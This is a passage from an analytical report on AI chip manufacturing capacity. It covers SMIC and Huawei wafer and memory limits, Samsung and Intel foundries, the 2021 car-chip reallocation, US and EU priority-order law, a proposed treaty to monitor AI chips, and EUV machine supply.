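Yield is the main reason to prefer phone chips. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137 mm² Kirin dies work, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded from similar reasoning that N+3 wouldn't be viable for data-centre chips. Huawei responded by making its dies smaller. Its previous accelerator, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm², and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the same defect density, this raises the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

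Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC gave a "relatively low percentage" of its capacity to Ascends because phone chips made better business sense. SMIC doesn't publish the split, but die sizes allow a rough estimate. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm², and at a yield of 35 percent, about 50 of them work. Each Ascend 950 uses two, so a wafer yields 25 chips, or 20 if 80 percent of finished packages work. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take about 4,400 wafers a month at the lower figure.

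A wafer also has room for about 450 Kirins, of which about 310 would work. If Huawei makes 40 million Kirins a year, they use nearly 11,000 wafers a month, more than twice as many as the new AI chips. The 40 million is an assumption, though Epoch AI says Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions. The wafers for 10 million Kirins could instead make about 640,000 Ascend 950s, which would increase Huawei's output of that chip by 60 percent.

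This estimate leaves out the 430,000 older 910Cs that Epoch AI also expects in 2026. Many of them probably use dies from 2025, when Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected SMIC to make more dies than Huawei had memory for.

### Whether wafers or memory limit China's output

Epoch AI thinks HBM is the main limit on how many Ascend AI chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before US export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. HBM made in China is enough for only a sixth of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year.

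| Ascends expected in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Not HBM, probably similar to phone memory |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The estimate of smuggled memory is highly speculative.

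Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, instead describe wafers as a more immediate limit than chip design. The two views are partly compatible, because half of Huawei's 2026 chips use no HBM. In 2025 Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM, and had considered ordinary memory unsuitable for the leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR, which uses no HBM, for reading prompts, the same job as Nvidia's Rubin CPX. Each additional 950PR needs logic wafers, so SMIC's capacity could well be the limit for this chip.

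Which view is right depends largely on the wafer estimates. Huawei's roughly 15,000 advanced wafers a month leave plenty for other designers if SMIC can make 60,000, but very little if the whole country makes fewer than 20,000. The competition for wafers suggests that the lower figure is closer, or that actual yields are worse than those assumed here. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon, which planned to make half a million AI chips in 2026, could get more wafers only if SMIC changed its commitments to other customers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was running at 93.7 percent of capacity across all its nodes.

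SMIC's phone business may also become harder to shrink. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argued that SMIC could give more wafers to AI because Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo could get their processors from TSMC. 郑 (2026) explains in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* that a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder. Until then, a foundry could make a Chinese-designed chip at 16 nm or below without a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. New chips now need a licence or an official finding that they aren't controlled. TSMC has reportedly suspended the affected orders. If those customers turn to SMIC, their phone, car and network chips will compete with Ascends for its most advanced lines.

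### Samsung

Samsung can make AI logic, HBM and advanced packages itself, and it has some AI customers. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung will make Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though TSMC will make them too. Tesla develops these chips largely for cars and robots, so they add little to data-centre capacity.

Samsung has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to Chiam and colleagues. They are probably referring to an inference chip (one for running models rather than training them) that uses technology Nvidia licensed from the start-up Groq in December 2025. Groq's designs keep data in fast memory on the logic die instead of in HBM. They avoid two of the scarcest inputs, HBM and CoWoS, which makes them better suited than an ordinary GPU to a manufacturer outside TSMC. Bajarin (2026) wrote in *The GPU Tsunami* in July that Tesla and Groq supported Samsung's strategy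 but were "not yet volume proof".

Samsung has less room to make AI logic chips than you might expect from its size as a chipmaker. Rißka points out that most of its fabs make only memory and that it expanded its logic capacity slowly. Its new Texas fab is due to deliver its first chips in 2027. Bajarin says Samsung also has to improve the yield of its advanced processes and has far less packaging capacity for outside customers than TSMC.

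Samsung and Intel don't publish the utilisation of their most advanced lines, but Epoch AI's supply estimate gives a rough idea of how much filling them could add. It assumes that TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's 5 and 3 nm wafers and that other companies make the remaining 36,000 or so a month. Even if those companies' lines were half empty, filling them would raise the world's supply of these wafers by only 10 percent. Lower yields on large dies would reduce the gain further.

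### Intel

Intel has less spare capacity because it needs much of what it has for its own processors. In January 2026 it told investors that it couldn't meet demand and was moving wafers from PC processors, especially cheap ones, to server processors. This helps AI data centres, which also need CPUs. The shortage shows that Intel's older lines weren't idle.

Intel is making its Panther Lake PC chips in volume on 18A, its newest process. In October 2025 its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said yields were good enough to supply Intel's own products but too low for normal profit margins. He did not expect them to reach the industry's usual level until 2027. A PC processor consists of several fairly small dies, so yields acceptable for Panther Lake could be far too low for a large GPU.

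Bajarin describes Intel's revenue from outside customers as small and expects AI companies to use its EMIB packaging before its wafers. This lets them test Intel as a supplier without risking their main chip on a process few others have used. Political support may also bring in some orders. Chiam and colleagues note that the US administration backs Intel and would look favourably on companies that use its fabs.

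### What it takes to move a design

A designer can take a chip's architecture to another foundry, but engineers have to redo everything that depends on the manufacturing process. They replace the basic circuit blocks with the new foundry's versions, lay out the chip again and check that every signal arrives on time. The circuits that connect the chip to memory and other chips are harder to move, because they depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors. The designer has to develop new versions of these circuits or license them.

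The foundry then makes a set of masks and runs test wafers, which spend months in the fab. If the chips have faults, the engineers correct the design and repeat part of the process. An accelerator also has to work with its HBM in the finished package, and customers test it in complete servers before ordering in volume.

A company that already works with Samsung wouldn't need the five years that Wei gave for adopting a new foundry, but it would still be unlikely to get large volumes within 18 months.

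Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest designers. Suppose the move takes 500 engineers a year, at $400,000 each, plus $100 million for masks, licences and test wafers (all invented numbers), for a total of $300 million. At the estimated gross profit of $545,000 per 3 nm wafer, Nvidia would earn that back on about 550 wafers. The same cost could make the move pointless for a start-up that needs only a few thousand wafers.

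Redesigning a chip for a second foundry takes both money and engineers, and the engineers are harder to replace. Nvidia releases new GPUs so often that a Samsung version of Rubin might arrive when customers already want Rubin's successor, and the engineers who worked on it would have had less time for that successor. Designing for two foundries from the start, as Tesla is doing, costs more but avoids the delay. It also lets a chip designer move orders to whichever foundry has room.

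### Moving phone and PC chips instead

Samsung and Intel could help AI companies indirectly if phone and PC companies moved their orders there, because TSMC could then use the freed wafers for accelerators. TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026) reported in February that TSMC's 3 nm capacity was fully booked through 2026–2027 and that some large customers were considering Samsung and Intel.

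Defects ruin a much smaller share of small chips than of large ones. Suppose TSMC has 0.05 defects per square centimetre and a competitor has 0.5 (both figures are invented). By the simple yield formula, 95 percent of 1 cm² phone chips work at TSMC and 61 percent at the competitor, so replacing one TSMC wafer takes about 1.6 of the competitor's. For 8 cm² accelerator dies, the yields are 67 percent and 2 percent, and replacing one TSMC wafer takes about 37. A competitor with a fairly poor process can therefore still help AI companies by taking over phone chip production, which frees TSMC wafers for accelerators.

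*TSMC Is Hiking 3nm Chip Prices Due to AI Demand* (Sha, May 2026) reported that Qualcomm was considering Samsung's 2 nm process for its next flagship phone processor, and might keep only the more expensive Pro version at TSMC. It also said that Apple had reportedly reached a preliminary agreement for Intel to make cheaper iPhone and Mac chips on 18A, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, though a preliminary agreement doesn't commit Apple to any number of wafers.

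Intel is further along in moving its own PC chips away from TSMC. TSMC makes the main dies of Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake processors at 3 nm, but Intel makes the main computing die of their successor, Panther Lake, on its own 18A process. As PC makers switch to Panther Lake, Intel needs fewer 3 nm wafers from TSMC. It still needs some, because TSMC makes the graphics die for some versions.

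At about 700 phone chips per wafer, moving 10 million chips out of TSMC would free about 14,000 wafers. At 3 nm, that is enough for a quarter of a gigawatt of Rubin systems, or about 200,000 TPUs. Moving 50 million chips a year would free enough for 1.3 gigawatts of Rubin systems. The gain depends on which node the phone chips would otherwise have used. If Qualcomm's next processor would have been made on TSMC's 2 nm lines, moving it to Samsung would free wafers that few accelerators can use yet.

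Bajarin estimates that demand for leading-edge wafers is 110 to 120 percent of capacity. To close that gap, customers would have to move production equal to 10 to 20 percent of capacity away from TSMC. If phones' share of leading-edge wafers is similar to their share of TSMC's revenue, which was 21 percent in the third quarter of 2026, this would mean moving roughly half to nearly all of TSMC's phone business. Samsung and Intel could hardly take on that much soon. Apple would move its cheaper chips in 2027 at the earliest, around the time TSMC's new 3 nm fabs begin production.

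## When governments ask for reallocation: the car-chip shortage of 2021

Governments can also ask or order manufacturers to move capacity. In the best-documented case, in early 2021, Germany and the United States pressed for more car chips, and TSMC gave those chips priority over other products.

### How carmakers lost their wafers

Carmakers closed their plants in the second quarter of 2020 because of the pandemic. They keep few parts in stock, so they suspended their chip supplies too. Clarke reports in *Germany asks TSMC to prioritize automotive chips* that demand from other industries rose during the year, and that the capacity had gone elsewhere by the time carmakers wanted chips again. Autoblog (2021) reported in January that carmakers around the world were shutting assembly lines, with Volkswagen, Ford and Toyota among those affected.

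Microcontrollers were among the main components carmakers lacked. A microcontroller is a small processor that runs a single system in a car, such as the brakes. TSMC makes them on older processes for chip companies, which usually sell them to parts suppliers, which then supply the carmakers.

That month Peter Altmaier, Germany's economy minister, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, and asked her to raise the shortage with TSMC. Taiwan's economy ministry confirmed receiving requests for car chips through diplomatic channels, The Elec reports. Wang then called in the country's main chipmakers and assured Germany that everyone would do their best, according to GPPi's *Cooperation Not Bartering* (2021). Taiwan was short of Covid vaccines, and its health minister brought up the possibility of exchanging chips for German doses. The US Department of Commerce also held meetings with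 chipmakers and their customers.

### What TSMC moved, and when it arrived

TSMC decided in January 2021 to give car chips top priority, according to Arnold (2021). In a May statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2021), it described "reallocating capacity from customers from other industries". Reuters (2021) has the capacity going "to" other industries, which must be a slip, since the statement was about helping carmakers. TSMC planned to make 60 percent more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020, and 30 percent more than in 2019.

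Based on the two percentages, if 2020 output was 100, output in 2019 was 123 and the target for 2021 was 160. Output had therefore fallen by about 19 percent in 2020, and more than a third of the increase only restored what TSMC had been making before the pandemic.

Most of the extra chips also came late in the year. Supply Chain Dive reports that output in the first half of 2021 was 30 percent higher than a year earlier. If TSMC's 2020 production was spread evenly over the year, the company had made only a quarter of 2021's extra microcontrollers by the end of June. To reach the target, output in the second half had to be 90 percent higher than a year earlier.

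In July Wei said the car-chip shortage should be "greatly reduced" from that quarter, but it lasted longer for carmakers. Daimler and Jaguar Land Rover warned that month of further lost sales, Autofile reports. *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021) reports that the shortage was still idling American car plants in September. Members of Congress made the same complaint in an October letter published by the Office of Debbie Dingell. GPPi wrote that month that Wang's assurance had not helped so far. That judgment is too harsh, since TSMC did make more car chips. But TSMC is only one of several manufacturers, and its chips still had to pass through other companies before they reached a car.

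TSMC didn't name the customers that lost capacity. It says its total shipments rose from 12.4 million wafers in 2020 to 14.2 million in 2021. Other customers as a group therefore probably missed out on additional wafers rather than receiving fewer than before, though some may have received fewer from the older lines that make microcontrollers.

It is also hard to say how much the governments contributed. TSMC made its decision in the same month that Altmaier's letter became public, but its customers were asking for the same thing, and no government appears to have ordered it to act.

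### Why AI chips are a harder case

Car chips took up little of TSMC's capacity, so a large percentage increase cost other customers little. By the headroom formula, a product that uses a share *s* of a line's wafers can increase its output by 60 percent if all the other users give up a fraction

*r* = 0.6 × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

of theirs. The 2 percent in the table is an invented figure for a small product such as car microcontrollers. The other shares are the estimates for AI chips given earlier.

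| Share of wafers before the increase | What other users must give up for 60% more |
|---|---|
| 2% (small product) | 1.2% of their wafers |
| 10% (AI, all advanced logic, 2025) | 6.7% |
| 60% (AI, 3 nm, 2026) | 90% |
| 86% (AI, 3 nm, 2027) | Impossible: all of their wafers would add only 16% |

In 2021, TSMC reallocated capacity to car chips. If a government had asked it to do the same for AI chips in 2026, TSMC would have had to stop making nearly everything else at 3 nm.

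TSMC also needs less persuading to favour AI chips than it did to favour car chips in 2021. Carmakers had lost their place in the queue, and political attention may have helped them get it back. AI designers already come ahead of phone and PC makers, so a government that favours AI would mostly be asking TSMC to continue. A request to protect phones would test political influence more, because TSMC would have to turn away its more profitable customers.

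Carmakers compete with AI companies more for memory than for logic wafers, because their microcontrollers are made on older production lines. In 2026, some carmakers protected their memory supply through three-year commercial agreements with Micron.

Taking capacity from cheap chips can also delay AI hardware. *Update on Exascale Systems* (Whitt, 2022) reports that Frontier, a US government supercomputer with 37,632 AMD GPUs, needed 60 million parts of 685 kinds, and that shortages affected 167 of those kinds, including ordinary voltage regulators and power modules. By mid-July 2021 only one part, an oscillator, was still short. The builders had enough oscillators for 63 of the 74 cabinets and spent three more weeks finding the remaining 8,000. The shortages pushed final delivery from summer to autumn. A government that reallocated older production lines to help AI could leave finished accelerators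 idle for lack of parts like these.

### Priority orders under American law

In February 2021, Senators Rubio and Coons (2021) asked President Biden to address the shortage using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President put some orders ahead of others. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) urged the government not to pick "winners or losers", and by May the White House seemed likely to reject the senators' idea, according to The Star's *Facing chips shortage, Biden may shelve blunt tool used in COVID fight* (2021). In September the administration considered using the law more narrowly, to make companies disclose their chip inventories and sales.

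The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) describes two government powers. The "priorities" power requires a company to fill certain contracts before others, whether they are with the government or between private companies. The "allocations" power lets the government direct materials, services and facilities, so it comes closer to dividing up a fab's capacity.

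According to NDIA, a defence industry association, an order with the lower of the two priority ratings, DO, goes ahead of unrated commercial orders if it would otherwise miss its delivery date. An order with the higher rating, DX, goes ahead of both. A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order for a radar can move a chip up the queue at a foundry.

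These orders are routine. The Defense Department reportedly places about 300,000 a year (Cecire, 2025, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*). They also reach chipmaking, and SkyWater Technology, an American foundry, tells suppliers how to handle them in its *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025). But there is no sign that the government used them to move commercial wafers to carmakers in 2021.

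The conditions for using these powers are loose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must deem their use "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply. Under the Act, these two findings apply to controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so the Defense Department doesn't need them for each routine order.

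A company that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of $10,000, a year in prison for those responsible, or both. The fine is trivial for a chipmaker, but SkyWater notes that the government can also seek an injunction that stops all other work until the rated orders are complete. A company that obeys an order is not liable for any damages that result, including those claimed by customers it delays, under a section of the law quoted by FEMA, the US emergency agency.

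For AI chips, the main limit on US government orders is that TSMC makes most of its advanced wafers in Taiwan, where those orders don't bind it. The US government could give Nvidia a rated order for accelerators and move to the front of Nvidia's queue, but other buyers would get fewer and the total would stay the same. To raise the total, an order would have to bind the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant. Most of these fall under Taiwanese or South Korean law, and in 2021 Taiwan's government relied on persuasion.

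Congress has also been extending the Act only for short periods. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, which stopped agencies from issuing new rated contracts but left the protection from lawsuits in place, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress later revived the law until September 2026. A stopgap bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the President signed it in September. The Act is now due to expire in December 2026.

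A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it for five years but limit the President's power to set priorities to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The responsible committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. Under these rules, a President who wanted to favour AI chips would first have to declare an emergency, and might have to stop after 18 months, before a new fab could open.

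President Trump says the government could use the Act for a different purpose, to rein in threats from AI, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

### Priority orders under European law

The European Union's Chips Act, adopted in 2023 partly in response to the pandemic shortages, sets much stricter conditions. Serious disruptions in chip supply or trade must be causing significant shortages, and those shortages must keep critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products, badly enough to seriously harm those sectors. If the European Commission has "concrete and reliable evidence" of both, it can ask the member states' governments to activate a crisis stage. They do this by qualified majority, for up to 12 months at a time.

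During a crisis, the Commission can make a chipmaker accept an order and put it first, but only as a last resort and at a fair price. The power covers factories with special status under the Act and companies that accepted the duty in return for public money. The Commission can't impose an order that a factory lacks the capacity or technology to fill, or that would unreasonably burden the company. As in the United States, the chipmaker isn't liable for contracts it has to break to comply.

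A company that refuses can face a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day, or about 1 percent of annual turnover over a year of 250 working days. If an order took 5 percent of a fab's output at a price 20 percent below what its AI customers pay, complying would cost the fab 1 percent of its turnover, about the same as the maximum penalty for a year of refusing. A larger order at the same discount would cost more than the penalty.

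Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) mentions no activation of the law's crisis stage, even when a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese authorities over the chipmaker Nexperia disrupted supplies. The law's list of critical sectors includes transport, health, defence and digital infrastructure, but not car manufacturing or consumer electronics. A repeat of 2021 that only stopped assembly lines might therefore not qualify, while a shortage of medical equipment could. Data-centre operators might also try to qualify as digital infrastructure, and if they succeeded, the law could move chips towards AI.

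The law doesn't define "serious disruption", so it is unclear whether heavy demand from AI companies could count as one. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) proposed a replacement, the Chips Act 2.0, and named poor crisis preparedness as one of the two problems it should solve. Freshfields explains that the proposal keeps the same test for a crisis but extends priority orders to packaging companies and some makers of equipment and materials. Its examples of early-warning signs include surges in demand or prices. Of the 2026 proposals, this one comes closest to protecting other industries from AI demand, though its priority-order rules don't single out AI chips. It could do little about leading-edge chips, for which the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia.

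American and European orders could also conflict. If a chipmaker in the EU receives a priority order from a country outside the EU, it has to tell the Commission, which can issue its own order if the foreign order would harm critical sectors.

### Steering fabs away from AI chips

Some people want governments to restrict the supply of AI chips instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from production onward and monitor how their owners use them. It would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the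 political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

To track new chips, inspectors would have to watch the fabs and confirm that a line declared as making phone chips makes nothing else. Counting wafers wouldn't show which chips they carry, so inspectors could approve each set of masks, check that no others enter the fab, and compare the finished dies with the approved designs. TSMC would have to show inspectors its customers' secrets. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as a risk of verification.

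The checks would have to be thorough, because diverting even a few wafers could break the draft's limits. One wafer makes about 20 two-die accelerators, which exceeds the limit of 16 H100s. The draft would also prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. If each accelerator performs 2 quadrillion calculations a second and runs at 40 percent efficiency (both assumptions), 20 of them would take two years to reach that total, and the accelerators from 100 wafers would take about a week. At its rate in the second quarter of 2026, TSMC made 100 wafers at 3 nm in less than half an hour.

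Those 100 wafers could not be made into ordinary accelerators without packaging and about 16,000 stacks of HBM, at eight stacks per accelerator. Few plants make HBM or do this packaging, so inspectors could monitor those plants as a second check. This check works less well for AI chips that use ordinary memory or keep their data on the logic die. Some products are also hard to classify, such as gaming GPUs, which can run AI models. A rule based on die size would push designers towards joining several smaller dies, as Huawei already does.

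A 3 nm line that makes phone chips could switch back to making accelerators almost at once if the masks still existed, though finished accelerators would take the usual four months or more to produce. Destroying the masks would add some delay, but the designers could make new ones from their files. The coalition would gain more time by dismantling the packaging lines, since new equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive. A country planning to break the agreement would therefore try to hide some packaging and HBM stacking capacity.

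If the agreement did stop the production of AI chips, it would be hard to fill the fabs with other orders. AI uses 60 percent of 3 nm wafers, so without it, phone and PC makers would have two and a half times as many wafers available as they use now. They couldn't sell that many chips, so much of the capacity would sit idle but in working order, and it would be expensive to maintain. TSMC and its host governments would then have a strong financial reason to want the agreement to end.

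## What if the world's EUV machines served AI?

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers run different processes, but their most advanced lines all need ASML's EUV machines, so the number of these machines sets an upper limit on the output of advanced AI chips outside China. In the March 2026 interview, Patel estimated how much AI capacity the machines could support if they were used only for AI. His method gives roughly 70 to 85 gigawatts of new AI systems a year for the machines in place in 2026, and 200 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade.

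### How many machines a gigawatt takes

An EUV machine prints one layer of a chip's pattern at a time. In each pass, it scans the pattern onto one small patch of the wafer after another, dozens in all, until it has covered the whole wafer. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, about 20 of which use EUV.

The 55,000 3 nm wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin systems therefore need 1.1 million EUV passes. Patel puts the total at roughly 2 million after adding the 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and the 170,000 DRAM wafers, but doesn't give a breakdown. The website Live in the Future cites an estimate that implies about 14 EUV layers at 5 nm. At that rate, the 5 nm wafers would need 84,000 passes, leaving about 816,000 for memory, or nearly five for each DRAM wafer.

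Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000

machines per gigawatt a year = 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4

He rounds this to 3.5 machines, which cost about $1.2 billion. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could easily afford the machines.

The speed of 75 wafers an hour looks low, since Live in the Future gives 230 for ASML's newest model. At 230, about 1.1 machines would be enough for a gigawatt a year. But older machines are slower, and some layers need a longer exposure than the one used to calculate that speed. Live in the Future cites a 2018 ASML rule that one machine can print a single layer on about 45,000 wafers a month. That comes to 540,000 passes a year, slightly below Patel's figure. The site's "generous" update of the rule, up to 60,000 wafers a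 month, gives 720,000 passes a year and 2.8 machines per gigawatt.

TSMC's output provides another check on Patel's speed of 75 wafers an hour. If TSMC made 2 million wafers at 3 nm and 2.3 million at 5 nm in 2026, as earlier estimates suggest, those wafers needed about 72 million EUV passes. At Patel's speed, that takes 122 machines, or 41 to 49 percent of the 250 to 300 he thinks chipmakers have installed. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026) says TSMC should buy nearly half of ASML's standard EUV machines in 2027. If TSMC owns a similar share of the existing machines, 75 wafers an hour is about the right average, though the machines could probably go faster if the rest of the line kept up.

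### AI's share of EUV work in 2026

In March Patel said the world was adding 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI capacity a year. Multiplying that by 3.5, the number of EUV machines needed per gigawatt, gives the number needed to make the chips. Dividing the result by the number of machines installed gives AI's share of EUV work.

| AI capacity added in a year | EUV machines needed | AI's share of EUV work | Headroom factor |
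|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 70 | 23–28% | 3.6–4.3 |
| 30 GW | 105 | 35–42% | 2.4–2.9 |

If every EUV machine served AI, output could rise by a factor of 2.4 to 4.3, as much as it would grow in about 11 to 19 months at 2.5-fold a year. The range of 20 to 30 gigawatts is plausible because AI's 60 percent share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers would come to 1.2 million wafers in 2026, enough for 22 gigawatts of Rubin systems. Nvidia was also still making Blackwell chips at 5 nm.

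AI's true share may be lower than the table shows, because the calculation treats every new system as a Rubin. Blackwell's 5 nm wafers need fewer EUV passes, and some of the memory in 2026's accelerators came from older DRAM processes that use less EUV.

### Why the other machines can't all switch

The EUV calculation gives much more headroom than the factor of 1.67 for TSMC's 3 nm lines in the same year. Most of the difference comes from machines in 5 nm, 2 nm and DRAM lines, which can't make 3 nm accelerator dies as currently set up.

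Patel's total treats these machines as one pool, but accelerators need logic and memory in a fixed proportion. By the breakdown above, about 59 percent of the EUV passes for a gigawatt are for logic and 41 percent for DRAM. If either logic or DRAM fabs had too few machines for their share, that shortage would limit how many accelerators could be made.

Moving EUV machines between the two kinds of fab would be slow. Each machine is so large that ASML takes it apart after building it, flies it to the customer on many planes, then reassembles and tests it, which takes many months. A company moving a used machine would face a similar job, and would first need an empty cleanroom for it. The receiving fab would also need more deposition and etching tools to match the added EUV capacity.

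Cleanrooms were already scarcer than EUV machines. Patel expected cleanrooms to be the main limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines to be the main limit by 2028 or 2029. Any extra HBM and accelerator dies would also have needed stacking and packaging capacity. The factor of 2.4 to 4.3 is therefore much too high as an estimate of what reallocation could have achieved in 2026. It is more useful for the end of the decade, when chipmakers may have had time to build the other capacity they need.

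### How many machines ASML can build

In March, Patel expected ASML to make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. He gave no figures for 2028 or 2029, so the table uses 87 and 93 to fill the gap. It counts the machines installed at the start of each year.

| Start of year | EUV machines installed | Yearly AI output if all served AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 250–300 | 71–86 GW |
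| 2027 | 320–370 | 91–106 GW |
| 2028 | 400–450 | 114–129 GW |
| 2029 | 487–537 | 139–153 GW |
| 2030 | 580–630 | 166–180 GW |
| 2031 | 680–730 | 194–209 GW |

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030. That is 52 gigawatts a year, or about a quarter of what roughly 700 machines could support.

ASML has since raised its planned capacity. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines, announced a 30 percent increase for 2027, and said it was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 104 to 110 in 2028, depending on whether the second increase is measured from 2026 or 2027 capacity. If both increases happen, ASML would reach Patel's figure for 2030 two years early.

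Even so, the total number of machines would grow only a little faster, because ASML adds each year's machines to a large existing stock. If it made 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, there would be about 50 more machines at the start of 2031 than in the table, enough for another 14 gigawatts a year. If it kept increasing production by 30 percent a year, there would be 840 to 890 machines, enough for 240 to 254 gigawatts a year.

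Demand has risen too. In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would "not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) also describes customers repeatedly raising their forecasts. LaPedus quotes a July estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that TSMC would get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV machines in 2027 but would want about 45. Seven more machines could process about 200,000 3 nm wafers a year, enough to make the logic chips for nearly 4 gigawatts of Rubin systems.

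EUV machines may therefore start to limit chip production in 2027, earlier than Patel expected. Customers may also be asking for more than they need because they expect a shortage, as some of TSMC's own customers do.

ASML can't respond quickly because its suppliers would have to expand with it. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes the light source, which produces ultraviolet light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser three times. The German company Zeiss makes the optics. Patel counts about 18 extremely precise mirrors in each machine, so 60 machines need more than a thousand, and he guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them. ASML's own buildings are less of a problem. A Reuters analysis cited by Live in the Future put ASML's maximum output without more factory space at 90 machines a year, but Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) says the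 company can carry out its expansion plans without new cleanrooms. In September, ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven, which should help later.

ASML's plans don't reliably predict how many machines it will ship. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, but it shipped only 48 that year, according to Reuters. The chip industry's downturn in 2023 probably explains much of the gap, since ASML has no reason to build machines nobody has ordered.

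That history supports a different view of the bottleneck. The Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips suggests that chipmakers may be holding back expansion because they remember earlier busts, and quotes Elon Musk's complaint that TSMC, Samsung and Micron expand too slowly. That caution would explain TSMC's low investment before the shortage, but it fits the second half of 2026 less well, with chipmakers asking for more machines than ASML can supply.

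Bits&Chips adds that Musk's planned Terafab could shift the bottleneck to ASML. Musk has talked of making a million wafers a month there. If each wafer needed 20 EUV passes, the factory would use about 400 machines at Patel's speed, more than chipmakers had worldwide at the start of 2026.

### More computing from each machine

To keep the arithmetic simple, Patel ignored improvements in the machines' speed. Zuhair reports in *ASML Set to Boost Chip Output 50% by 2030* that a 1-kilowatt light source could raise chip output by half by 2030 through equipment upgrades alone. A stronger source exposes each patch of the wafer faster, although moving the wafer still takes time. If every machine got the full benefit, 700 of them could support 300 gigawatts a year instead of 200. ASML offers upgrades for all its EUV models, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), but the oldest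 machines may not be able to use the 1-kilowatt source.

The number of EUV passes also depends on the chip's design and manufacturing process. Live in the Future estimates that TSMC's original 3 nm process needed about 25 EUV layers and that the simpler N3E needs about 19. At 25 layers, a gigawatt of Rubin systems would take about 14 percent more EUV passes than Patel calculated.

Memory is moving the other way for now, because newer DRAM processes use more EUV layers. Each extra layer on the 170,000 DRAM wafers needed for a gigawatt adds 8.5 percent to the gigawatt's total EUV passes. Memory makers hope to reverse this with 3D DRAM, which gets many more bits from each pass by stacking the memory cells vertically. Patel expects 3D DRAM around the end of the decade or early in the next. Switching to it would require memory makers to replace much of the other equipment in their fabs.

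Gigawatts are also an imperfect measure of computing. AI chips use roughly one watt per square millimetre of silicon. Patel says designers could double that with better cooling and might get 20 percent more performance. Chips from the same wafers would then use twice as much power but do only 1.2 times as much work. A forecast in gigawatts could therefore rise a lot without any more chips being made.

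### What long-range forecasts assume

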